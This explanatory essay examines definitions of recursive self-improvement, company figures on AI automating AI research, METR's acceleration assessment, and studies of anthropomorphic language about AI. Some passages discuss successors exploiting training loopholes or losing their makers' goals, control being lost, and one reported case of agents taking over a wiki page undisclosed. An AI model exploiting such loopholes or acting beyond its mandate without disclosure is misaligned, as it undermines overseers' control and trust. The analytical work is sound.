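Lermen objects that people now use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) whenever AI automates AI research. Lermen's example is OpenAI, which has described RSI as its goal while projecting full AI researchers by 2028. Lermen considers that automated research, and thinks the difference between it and an AI rewriting itself matters for safety.

The difference comes from the weights, which researchers can only partly interpret. Lermen imagines an AI whose working memory is too small for research. A seed AI would find and enlarge the relevant part of its own program. A current model might notice the same weakness without knowing how to fix it. Like human researchers, it would have to try different data, settings and training tasks and keep whatever raises the scores.

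An AI that edited its own running program could use the improvement immediately, so Lermen, like Yudkowsky, thinks a very fast takeoff would be likely. Automated researchers have to wait for experiments and training runs, so Lermen expects slower progress from them, but still a substantial speedup in AI development.

The other consequence is that an AI may not be able to pass on its goals. An AI that understood how its program represented its goals could, in principle, leave that part alone while changing the rest. A model that trains a successor from scratch can't do this, because the successor begins with new weights and gets its goals from its training data and from how an evaluator scores its attempts. The older model then has the same alignment problem as human developers, who also can't be sure that a new system will pursue the goals they intended. Lermen adds that the successor might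 learn to exploit loopholes in training tasks that a less capable model had designed. Small risks could also add up over many generations. If each new model had an independent 95% chance of keeping its maker's goals, the goals would survive ten generations only about 60% of the time.

A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a similar distinction. In "easy RSI", AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In "hard RSI", a model changes its own structure and keeps exactly the same memories and goals. The post concludes that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment, but this relies on a definition that assumes the goals stay the same. A real program that edited itself could damage its goals by mistake, which Yudkowsky treated in 2001 as a serious design problem. Preserving the goals also helps people only if the goals are good, since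 harmful ones would carry over into every later version.

Yudkowsky and Lermen also draw different lessons from neural networks that don't understand their own weights. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the comfortable assumptions that designers should not rely on. Such an AI would lack the skill to rewrite its goal system completely or to resist when its programmers changed it. Lermen worries that it also can't reliably pass its goals on to the models it trains. Both points can hold, because a model that doesn't understand its own weights may be easier for its developers to correct even though the model it trains is harder for anyone to predict.

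An AI with goals of its own might hesitate to build a successor. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* treats self-improvement as one AI employing other, more specialised AIs, which is worthwhile for the first AI only if they further its goal. The forum post suggests that weaker AIs might even cooperate with people to solve alignment and slow the race to superintelligence, since a misaligned successor would threaten them too. Both arguments depend on the AI having lasting aims and planning around them. Nobody has shown that this is true of the agents now doing research at AI companies, and those agents may simply carry on with the next task.

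People who prefer the wider meaning can cite Good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reads him as describing a feedback process in the development of AI, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, counts any process in which AI facilitates its own research and development as recursive self-improvement. The report uses "self" in a purely structural sense, to mean that AI both does the improving and gets improved, without implying a single system with an identity. Even the report's narrowest sense of the term, in which AI writes code and designs for the next generation of systems, is what Lermen would call automated research.

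Writers had questioned the word "self" well before this. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* points out that after enough rewriting, little of the original code would remain, which makes it doubtful that the same "self" has improved. The paper suggests keeping the initials but changing the words to "Recursive Source-code Improvement". In 2002, prompted by McDermott's complaint about wishful names, Yudkowsky proposed a more practical test, under which an AI may say "I" when modelling itself differs in some material way from modelling another AI that looks just like it. By that test, "self" adds little to the description of automated research, because a coding agent that improves its own company's next model would probably do much the same work on a competitor's.

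Good's argument shows that the idea was broad from the beginning. But the phrase came more than 35 years later, and Yudkowsky attached it to self-understanding and self-modification, so Lermen is right about how the term was first used. The stronger part of the objection, which doesn't depend on this history, is that someone who argued in 2008 that RSI would be extremely fast was reasoning about a program with direct access to its own mind. That argument doesn't automatically apply to a company full of coding agents. Lermen still expects either process to end in humans losing control unless something changes.

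### One model under five definitions

GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that Codex helped people to develop, shows how much depends on the choice.

| Definition | What it requires | Does GPT-6.2 Astra count? |
|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues (2026) | AI facilitates AI research and development | Yes |
| Clark's prosaic version (2026) | A compounding speed-up in an AI company's productivity | Only as part of a longer trend |
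| *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity* (2015) | The system gets better at getting better | Only if the new model is also better at improving AI |
| Anthropic (2026) | AI designs and develops its successor fully autonomously | No |
| Lermen's narrow sense, after Yudkowsky (2008) | An AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on | No |

The two refusals have different causes, and more automation would remove only one of them. If Codex had chosen the goals, run every experiment and trained GPT-6.2 Astra with nobody involved, the model would have met Anthropic's definition but not Lermen's, because Codex would have built a new model while the one it was running on stayed the same.

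## Company statements about AI building AI, and the measurements behind them

Whether a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra meets any of these definitions depends on facts that its developer may not publish. In 2025 company leaders talked about self-improvement but released very few such facts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that using existing AI to help create better AI was "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He conceded that this was different from a system updating its own code autonomously, but the word "larval" implies that the first will develop into the second. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He gave no measurements and did not say whether the systems were changing themselves or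 helping engineers to change them.

That October, Altman set targets for OpenAI to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028, according to *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025). During 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released figures on how much AI contributes to their research.

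### What Anthropic counted

Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges into its codebase, according to the best-known figure in the company's June 2026 essay. The share was in the low single digits before the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but those estimates included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is conservative because Anthropic cannot trace everything Claude writes and because people did not type all of the remaining lines.

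Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Combining the two figures shows that the counting is imprecise. If Claude writes at least 80% of the code, the rest could be as much as 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they did then, and one told colleagues that they had written no code for about five months. Much of the rest is probably code by Claude that was not traced to it, or the output of other software.

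Some of the extra code also goes into work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labor, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

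A poll in March 2026 avoided this problem by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway. The median estimate among 130 research employees was that they produced about 4 times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed that AI was making them faster. The trial shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it is a poor guide to current speeds because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

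A fourfold gain in output is also easy to confuse with working four times as fast. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research explains what the stronger claim would require. Anthropic would have to find its AI exactly as useful as having staff who worked four times as fast without AI at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time. An engineer could honestly report producing four times as much code and analysis with a much smaller gain in overall speed.

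METR had already criticised Anthropic for using a staff survey to support the opposite kind of conclusion. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a survey of how staff used the company's models as evidence that the models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but considered the survey weak evidence for it, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Staff opinion is weak evidence whether a company uses it to show that AI is powerful or that it is safe.

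Anthropic's remaining figure concerns judgement, which is more central to research than typing. Its staff collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. They showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

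In all 129 cases behind the 64% figure, the researcher had gone wrong, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Without that detail, the figure sounds as though Claude now has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic says in the essay that the comparison is not like for like. In a footnote, it adds that the models won only about 20% of the time when it ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move had been strong. Neither percentage shows how often Claude would beat a researcher over an ordinary week, because that depends on how often researchers go wrong. The comparison between models is more informative, because both faced the same 129 moments and Mythos Preview won about 17 more.

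### Why a share of code is not a speed

None of these figures measures how quickly AI is improving. Suppose coding takes 40% of research time and becomes 8 times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. By Amdahl's law, research overall becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.4/8) = 1.54 times faster. The 40% is an assumption, and the 8 comes from Anthropic's count of lines of code, which probably overstates the gain in coding speed. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

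| Share of research time spent on coding | Coding 4 times faster | Coding 8 times faster | Instant coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.82 | 2.11 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.50 | 3.33 | 5.00 |

For most of these values, the share of time spent coding matters more than the coding speed. At a 40% share, raising the coding speed-up from 4 to 8 times raises the overall speed-up only from 1.43 to 1.54 times. Depending on the share, an eightfold gain in coding speed could make the work as a whole 21% faster or more than 200% faster, and Anthropic's essay does not give the share.

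The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which can make the answer too high or too low. More code takes longer to review. If review had taken 10% of research time and review time doubled, the speed-up in the first example would fall from 1.54 to 1.33. But when code takes less effort to write, researchers can run experiments they would once have skipped, and some of those will lead to improvements. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is work Claude does well. If that is right, automating the routine work would speed up progress a good deal even if Claude never learned to choose research directions.

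Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful rather than "a great leap". That was a fair reading of the code figures, but they are equally compatible with a modest speed-up and a large one. Finding out which it was required measuring the models' progress directly.

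### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including data on unreleased models.

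The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic's models would gain about as much in one year as they previously gained in two. This does not mean that the models became twice as capable or that each researcher worked twice as fast.

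The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. These estimates are for well-specified tasks, the kind that software can score.

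Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change in the rate of progress. Including the unreleased internal models makes that reading much harder to defend. It also raised the estimate, which had been about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

A doubling in the growth of capabilities probably implies that research work more than doubled in speed, so it is closer to a claim of fourfold productivity than it may sound. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power in training and partly because researchers find more efficient methods. Suppose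 each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If the contribution from computing power stayed the same, doubling the total from two units to four would require three units from better methods, three times as much as before.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, if the two are equally important, progress rises with the square root of each, so tripling progress through labour alone would take nine times as much labour. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times as much labour, rising to perhaps 10 after allowing for the easiest discoveries running out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about 12 times, which Cotra calls a surprisingly good match. The history of such self-estimates makes it weak confirmation.

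Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that labour alone caused the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiments also use compute, and a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong reason to buy more. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Making progress 2.5 times faster would take about 5.3 times as much labour if compute stayed the same, but only 2.5 times as much if compute rose in step with labour. By this account, AI is responsible for less than half of the acceleration, rather than the roughly 80% METR tentatively suggested.

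Tadepalli's argument is a good reason not to rely on the 80%, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought more chips because Claude had made its researchers faster, AI helped cause that part of the acceleration too. METR thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the faster growth began.

### Invitation, redaction and "not yet by a factor of 2"

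Eryk Salvaggio, who writes about technology and society, describes METR's report as "commissioned by Anthropic" in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). This is misleading if it suggests that Anthropic paid for the report. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that Anthropic invited METR in. But METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though it does accept access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies meter AI use. It also depends on companies' goodwill for access, which limits its independence.

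Anthropic's control over the text is a bigger problem for readers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, although METR could say that it had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material "could accelerate other AI developers", which is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to competitors. But outsiders still can't check the most important steps in the assessment. For instance, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

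Unpublished evidence can support a stronger claim than the one a company makes publicly. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence in this assessment because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

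The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to the number 2. Its threshold for dramatic acceleration applies when progress is, or soon will be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's results as showing that it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a defensible description of the central estimate, but it led readers to think that Anthropic was further from its own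 limit than the company privately believed.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached Altman's first target, an "automated research intern." OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so a system could meet it whether it finished one in ten such tasks or nine in ten.

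OpenAI published some success rates in a November follow-up post, *The jagged frontier*. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied sharply with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

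These results are consistent with the September announcement, since a system can sometimes finish a three-day task and still often fail a three-hour one. But the word "can" leaves out how often the system succeeds. "Intern" also suggests a person who is reliable at small jobs and gets more of them right each week, whereas these agents are excellent at some jobs and poor at others that would take a person just as long.

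OpenAI's figures look low beside the public benchmarks in Anthropic's essay. METR measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. By that measure, Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks, and Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. Seven months after Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, OpenAI's agents were still finishing slightly under half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. The two results come from different models and different tasks, so the gap is not a reliable comparison of the companies. It probably exists because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and fixed scoring, which everyday research often lacks.

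OpenAI also reported using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, a figure repeated by Fortune (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Effort is an input to research, as is the $23,000 a day that some researchers were spending on agents by November. OpenAI wrote in September that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures did.

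A claim from July received less scrutiny. OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. This is a fairly literal case of AI helping to build AI, but Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found no mention of it in the model's 81-page system card, the document where a company reports tests of a model's abilities and risks.

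### Google DeepMind's two answers

Google DeepMind gave two seemingly different accounts of its AI progress within about two months. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in that progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

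Both statements can be true, because one is about the rate of progress and the other is about its causes. For example, a laboratory's models might improve by 10 points every year, at first entirely through people's work. A few years later, with the easy ideas gone, people might contribute 6 of those points and AI the other 4. AI would then be a major factor in the gains, but progress would be no faster. A company can also release models more often without improving them any faster over a year.

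This does not fully resolve the conflict. In October the company also attributed one model's above-trend score, that of Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. If Argon's score is among the recent gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind, his explanation conflicts with the company's, or at least stresses different causes. The interview may also reflect newer work. Kavukcuoglu was plainly using RSI in a broad sense, with people still involved, and the same facts would not count as RSI under Anthropic's definition.

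In the October figures, AI was writing most of the code at Google DeepMind, but the company's capability index rose no faster than before. Anthropic had a similar majority of AI-written code, and its index rose about twice as fast. The companies measure both code share and capability differently, but a reader could not have predicted either result from the share of code alone.

### Research without a fixed score

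Salvaggio's main objection is that the evidence for acceleration comes from tasks whose answers software can check. Companies train their models on tasks of this kind, so fast gains on them are unsurprising. Salvaggio accepts that the gains are real and include programming, but does not think they show that a system is acquiring the abilities it would need to drive its own improvement.

Kirgis and colleagues tested some of those abilities. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up their findings. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would any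 other submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents began with ideas close to those of the human authors, rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented the weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and left more than half of the model budget unspent. They had to consult AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the problems that the human authors later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text.

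Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were not close to the threshold, and a second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex harness produced nearly all the same failures. The models' age is a more serious limitation, because newer models have replaced both. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

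Agents still seem to have difficulty choosing what to study. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a coding agent chose its own questions and completed five papers on them. AI reviewers gave the papers favourable or borderline ratings for a workshop, which has a lower bar than the main conference, but rated their novelty low. The agent also still depended on people for direction, since its choice of topic shifted with the one or two sentences they had used to describe the research area.

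Salvaggio compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Without fresh input, the system amplifies its own output until it is only noise. The comparison fits the agents that kept revising the same failing papers fairly well. But none of the three companies runs a closed loop. People at OpenAI set the priorities and judge the results, so they supply the outside input that Salvaggio says a closed loop lacks. The comparison is a good argument against assuming that full automation will follow smoothly from partial automation, but a weaker one against METR's finding, which concerns a company where people and AI work together.

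### Commercial incentives and unwelcome results

Critics also point to the companies' financial interests. A company that seems close to automating its own research is attractive to investors. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Tom's Hardware observed that Anthropic published its June figures days after filing to go public. METR's assessment came out on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares were due to begin trading. According to Salvaggio, the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

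The timing is a reason to check the figures, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Investors may welcome a claim of rapid progress, but the same claim can attract regulators and bring a company closer to the limits in its own safety policy. Anthropic's statements fit these mixed incentives. It led with 8 times as much code in an essay for the general public, and chose "not yet by a factor of 2" in a report about risk, where a higher number would have been awkward. We wouldn't expect the second phrase if companies always exaggerated.

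Defenders can reply that companies publish results that hurt them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, began as a sceptic of these reports and came to value them because Anthropic was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But news that a model is dangerously capable can also serve as an advertisement for it, so results that make the products look weak are better evidence of candour. OpenAI published its agents' 75% failure rate on inference code, and Google DeepMind reported no speed-up while its competitors were reporting large ones. Anthropic published the test in which its models beat strong human choices only a fifth of the time, although it put that result in a footnote and the 64% in the main text.

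A company that publishes some unwelcome results may still have left out others. Mowshowitz approved of the Risk Report on the condition that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. In September, when OpenAI was announcing its research intern, Fortune reported evidence that a swarm of the company's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

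## How common this language is in news, research papers and everyday speech

To find out how common such wording is beyond a few prominent company statements, researchers count words and phrases in large collections of text. Most have counted anthropomorphic language, which attributes human capacities such as thinking or wanting to a system. The obvious method is to search for verbs like "thinks" and "knows", but this misses any wording the researchers did not think of.

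### How AnthroScore works

*AnthroScore* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a text describes a system as a person, without relying on a list of words. It hides the system's name in a sentence and uses RoBERTa, a language model built to fill in missing words, to measure whether "he" or "she" fits the gap better than "it".

One of their examples is "The machine learning model will start to become aware of the visual world." With the subject hidden, it reads "____ will start to become aware of the visual world." RoBERTa gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The software adds up the probabilities of "he", "she", "him" and "her", then divides that total by the total for "it" and "its". The score is the natural logarithm of this ratio. For example, if the human pronouns totalled 30% and the non-human ones 10%, the ratio would be 3 and the score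 about 1.1. If the totals were 2% and 50%, the ratio would be 0.04 and the score about −3.2. A score of zero means that both kinds of pronoun are equally likely.

Most technical writing scores far below zero. In a random sample of 300 sentences, the average was −3.28, a score at which "it" is about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun. Researchers usually write about their systems as things, and the counts cover the exceptions.

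Two of the researchers also judged whether 400 sentences were anthropomorphic, without seeing the scores. The sentences they considered anthropomorphic were more likely to score above average, so the measure tracks human judgement. But on the random sample the two agreed only moderately until they had discussed their differences. One difficulty was the verb "learn". They decided that saying a model "learns" patterns from data does not treat it as a person, because finding patterns is what such models are for. "Learn" is a dead metaphor there, a figure of speech so familiar that people no longer notice it. AnthroScore cannot apply that decision, and "learn" is among the verbs most typical of its high-scoring sentences.

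A sentence can also score high without being false or crediting AI with a mind. One high-scoring example in the paper simply reports that an AI system defeated human players. Another states that large language models "don't actually think". It scores high because people are the usual subjects of "think", even though its writer was trying to correct the impression that the score is meant to detect.

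*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a newer method that can handle denials. It gives a language model written rules for marking phrases, and the rules exclude denials. They count "AI creates content" as anthropomorphic but not "AI is used to create content". The results depend on how clear the rules are. These rules forbid marking a phrase merely because AI is its grammatical subject, yet they count "The system identifies the problem", which could also describe a simple device such as a smoke alarm.

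### Research papers

Cheng and colleagues applied AnthroScore to the abstracts of 601,964 computer science and statistics papers posted online between 2007 and 2023, and to 55,185 abstracts from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational linguistics. Average scores rose over time in both collections. Papers about language models scored higher than other papers.

A later study, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025), counted an abstract as anthropomorphic if the score was above zero for at least one sentence. Across 158,847 computer science papers, the share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers that mention large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

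Because of the "at least one sentence" rule, these figures depend partly on how many sentences in an abstract mention a system. If each such sentence has a 10% chance of scoring above zero, an abstract with four of them has a 34% chance of counting as anthropomorphic, and an abstract with five has a 41% chance. One extra sentence of this kind per abstract could therefore produce the whole rise without any change in how researchers describe their systems. The earlier study's averages do not have this problem, and they rose too, so the trend is probably real, though its size is less certain.

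The size of the share is even harder to interpret. By the same rule, the share in the ACL Anthology rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022, far below the 34% for computer science as a whole a month later. Yet computational linguistics had the highest average score of any large field in the earlier study. It is therefore safer to compare one collection over time than to compare different collections.

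Ibrahim and Cheng found some of the highest shares in papers on ethics and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Some of those papers may mention human-like descriptions to question them, while others may use them because nothing shorter is available. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to try other approaches without abandoning human comparisons, which have inspired useful techniques.

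### News coverage

Cheng and colleagues also scored 13,719 news headlines and opening lines about the papers in their collection. These were more anthropomorphic than the abstracts, but showed no significant rise over time. Journalists probably add some of the anthropomorphic language, but headlines also need short, active sentences, and "AI beats doctors" takes less space than an account of who tested what.

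*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared articles published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites and used software to label 49,120 sentences using frame semantics, which sorts words by the kind of situation they evoke and the role each participant plays. In "artists warn against AI", for example, "warn" evokes a warning, the artists are the speaker and AI is the topic. The researchers then looked for sentences in which AI itself played a role such as speaker or thinker.

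Anthropomorphic sentences fell from 3.22% of the total before ChatGPT's launch to 2.33% after it. Stories about image generators, of the "here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50" variety, partly explain the drop, because they had supplied more than a fifth of these sentences before the launch. But the number of articles per month rose more than sixfold, so the number of anthropomorphic sentences still grew from 190 to 1,011. An ordinary news reader would therefore have met much more of this language after the launch.

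The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, while human-like descriptions of AI became less common. This suggests that alarming coverage and human-like descriptions are separate habits.

Individual sentences were again hard to judge. Two annotators sorted samples by how strongly they humanised AI, and agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute this to training, as the annotator from computer science tended to see established technical terms where the one from the social sciences saw human qualities. Because specialists can read the same sentence so differently, counting such sentences cannot show how ordinary readers understand them.

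Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University ran a much larger search and also found less humanising language than they expected. They looked for mental verbs near terms such as "AI" and "ChatGPT" in more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, according to Holistic News' *You Think AI Knows What It’s Doing. That Illusion Can Be Dangerous*. News From The States reports that they found journalists did not typically describe AI in human terms, and that even "learns" did not always imply that AI was like a person once they considered the context.

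### Caution as a habit of the newsroom

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, studied the morals of 8,924 articles about AI published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models state each article's moral in one sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. North American articles tended to emphasise "skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed", while articles from the other regions put more emphasis on "progress", "prosperity" and "collaboration".

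Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North American coverage than elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap shrank to 5.0 points. They conclude that most of the caution reflects the general negativity of North American news. But the adjustment may remove too much, because warning about AI is itself likely to make an article negative.

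Their comparison with 4,000 articles on other subjects avoids this difficulty. In their model, North American articles about AI were less likely to be negative than those about other subjects (33.1% against 40.8%), though both figures were well above those for other regions. The comparison articles were not a sample of all news, since each had turned up in a search for "AI" without being mainly about it. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat the tone of American coverage as a measure of how dangerous AI is, although a cautionary story can still be accurate.

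### The public's own metaphors

News counts measure what people could have read. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) studied how people think of AI by asking Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". The researchers recruited 12,933 people, about a thousand a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and kept 11,790 usable answers. They used software to group answers with similar meanings, then merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors. The table shows some of them.

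| AI is like a ... | Share of answers | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | No significant change |
| Brain | 10% | No significant change |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose |
| Robot | 8% | Rose |
| Computer | 7% | Fell |
| Child | 4% | Rose |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose |
| Friend | 2% | Rose |
| Lifeform | 2% | No significant change |
| God | 1% | Rose |
| Thief | 0.5% | No significant change |

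The researchers scored each answer with the yes-or-no version of AnthroScore. It counts "AI is a teacher" as human-like because "He is a teacher" is a far more probable sentence than "It is a teacher". By this measure, human-like metaphors became 34% more common. The answers also became 41% warmer, meaning closer to words such as "friendly" and "kind", but 8% less suggestive of competence, while the models were improving. A growing sense of what AI could do therefore does not fully explain the change in people's metaphors.

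The rise in human-likeness partly reflects the rise of "assistant", "teacher" and "friend", since these words normally refer to people. This does not mean that more Americans believed AI had a mind. Someone who calls a chatbot an assistant may only mean that it does small jobs. Companies also sell chatbots as assistants, and people may have repeated the product description.

People who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more and be more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief tended to be less trusting and less willing. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness raised this to 21%. Human-likeness was a weaker predictor than warmth or competence. Women and non-binary people gave more human-like metaphors than men but trusted AI less.

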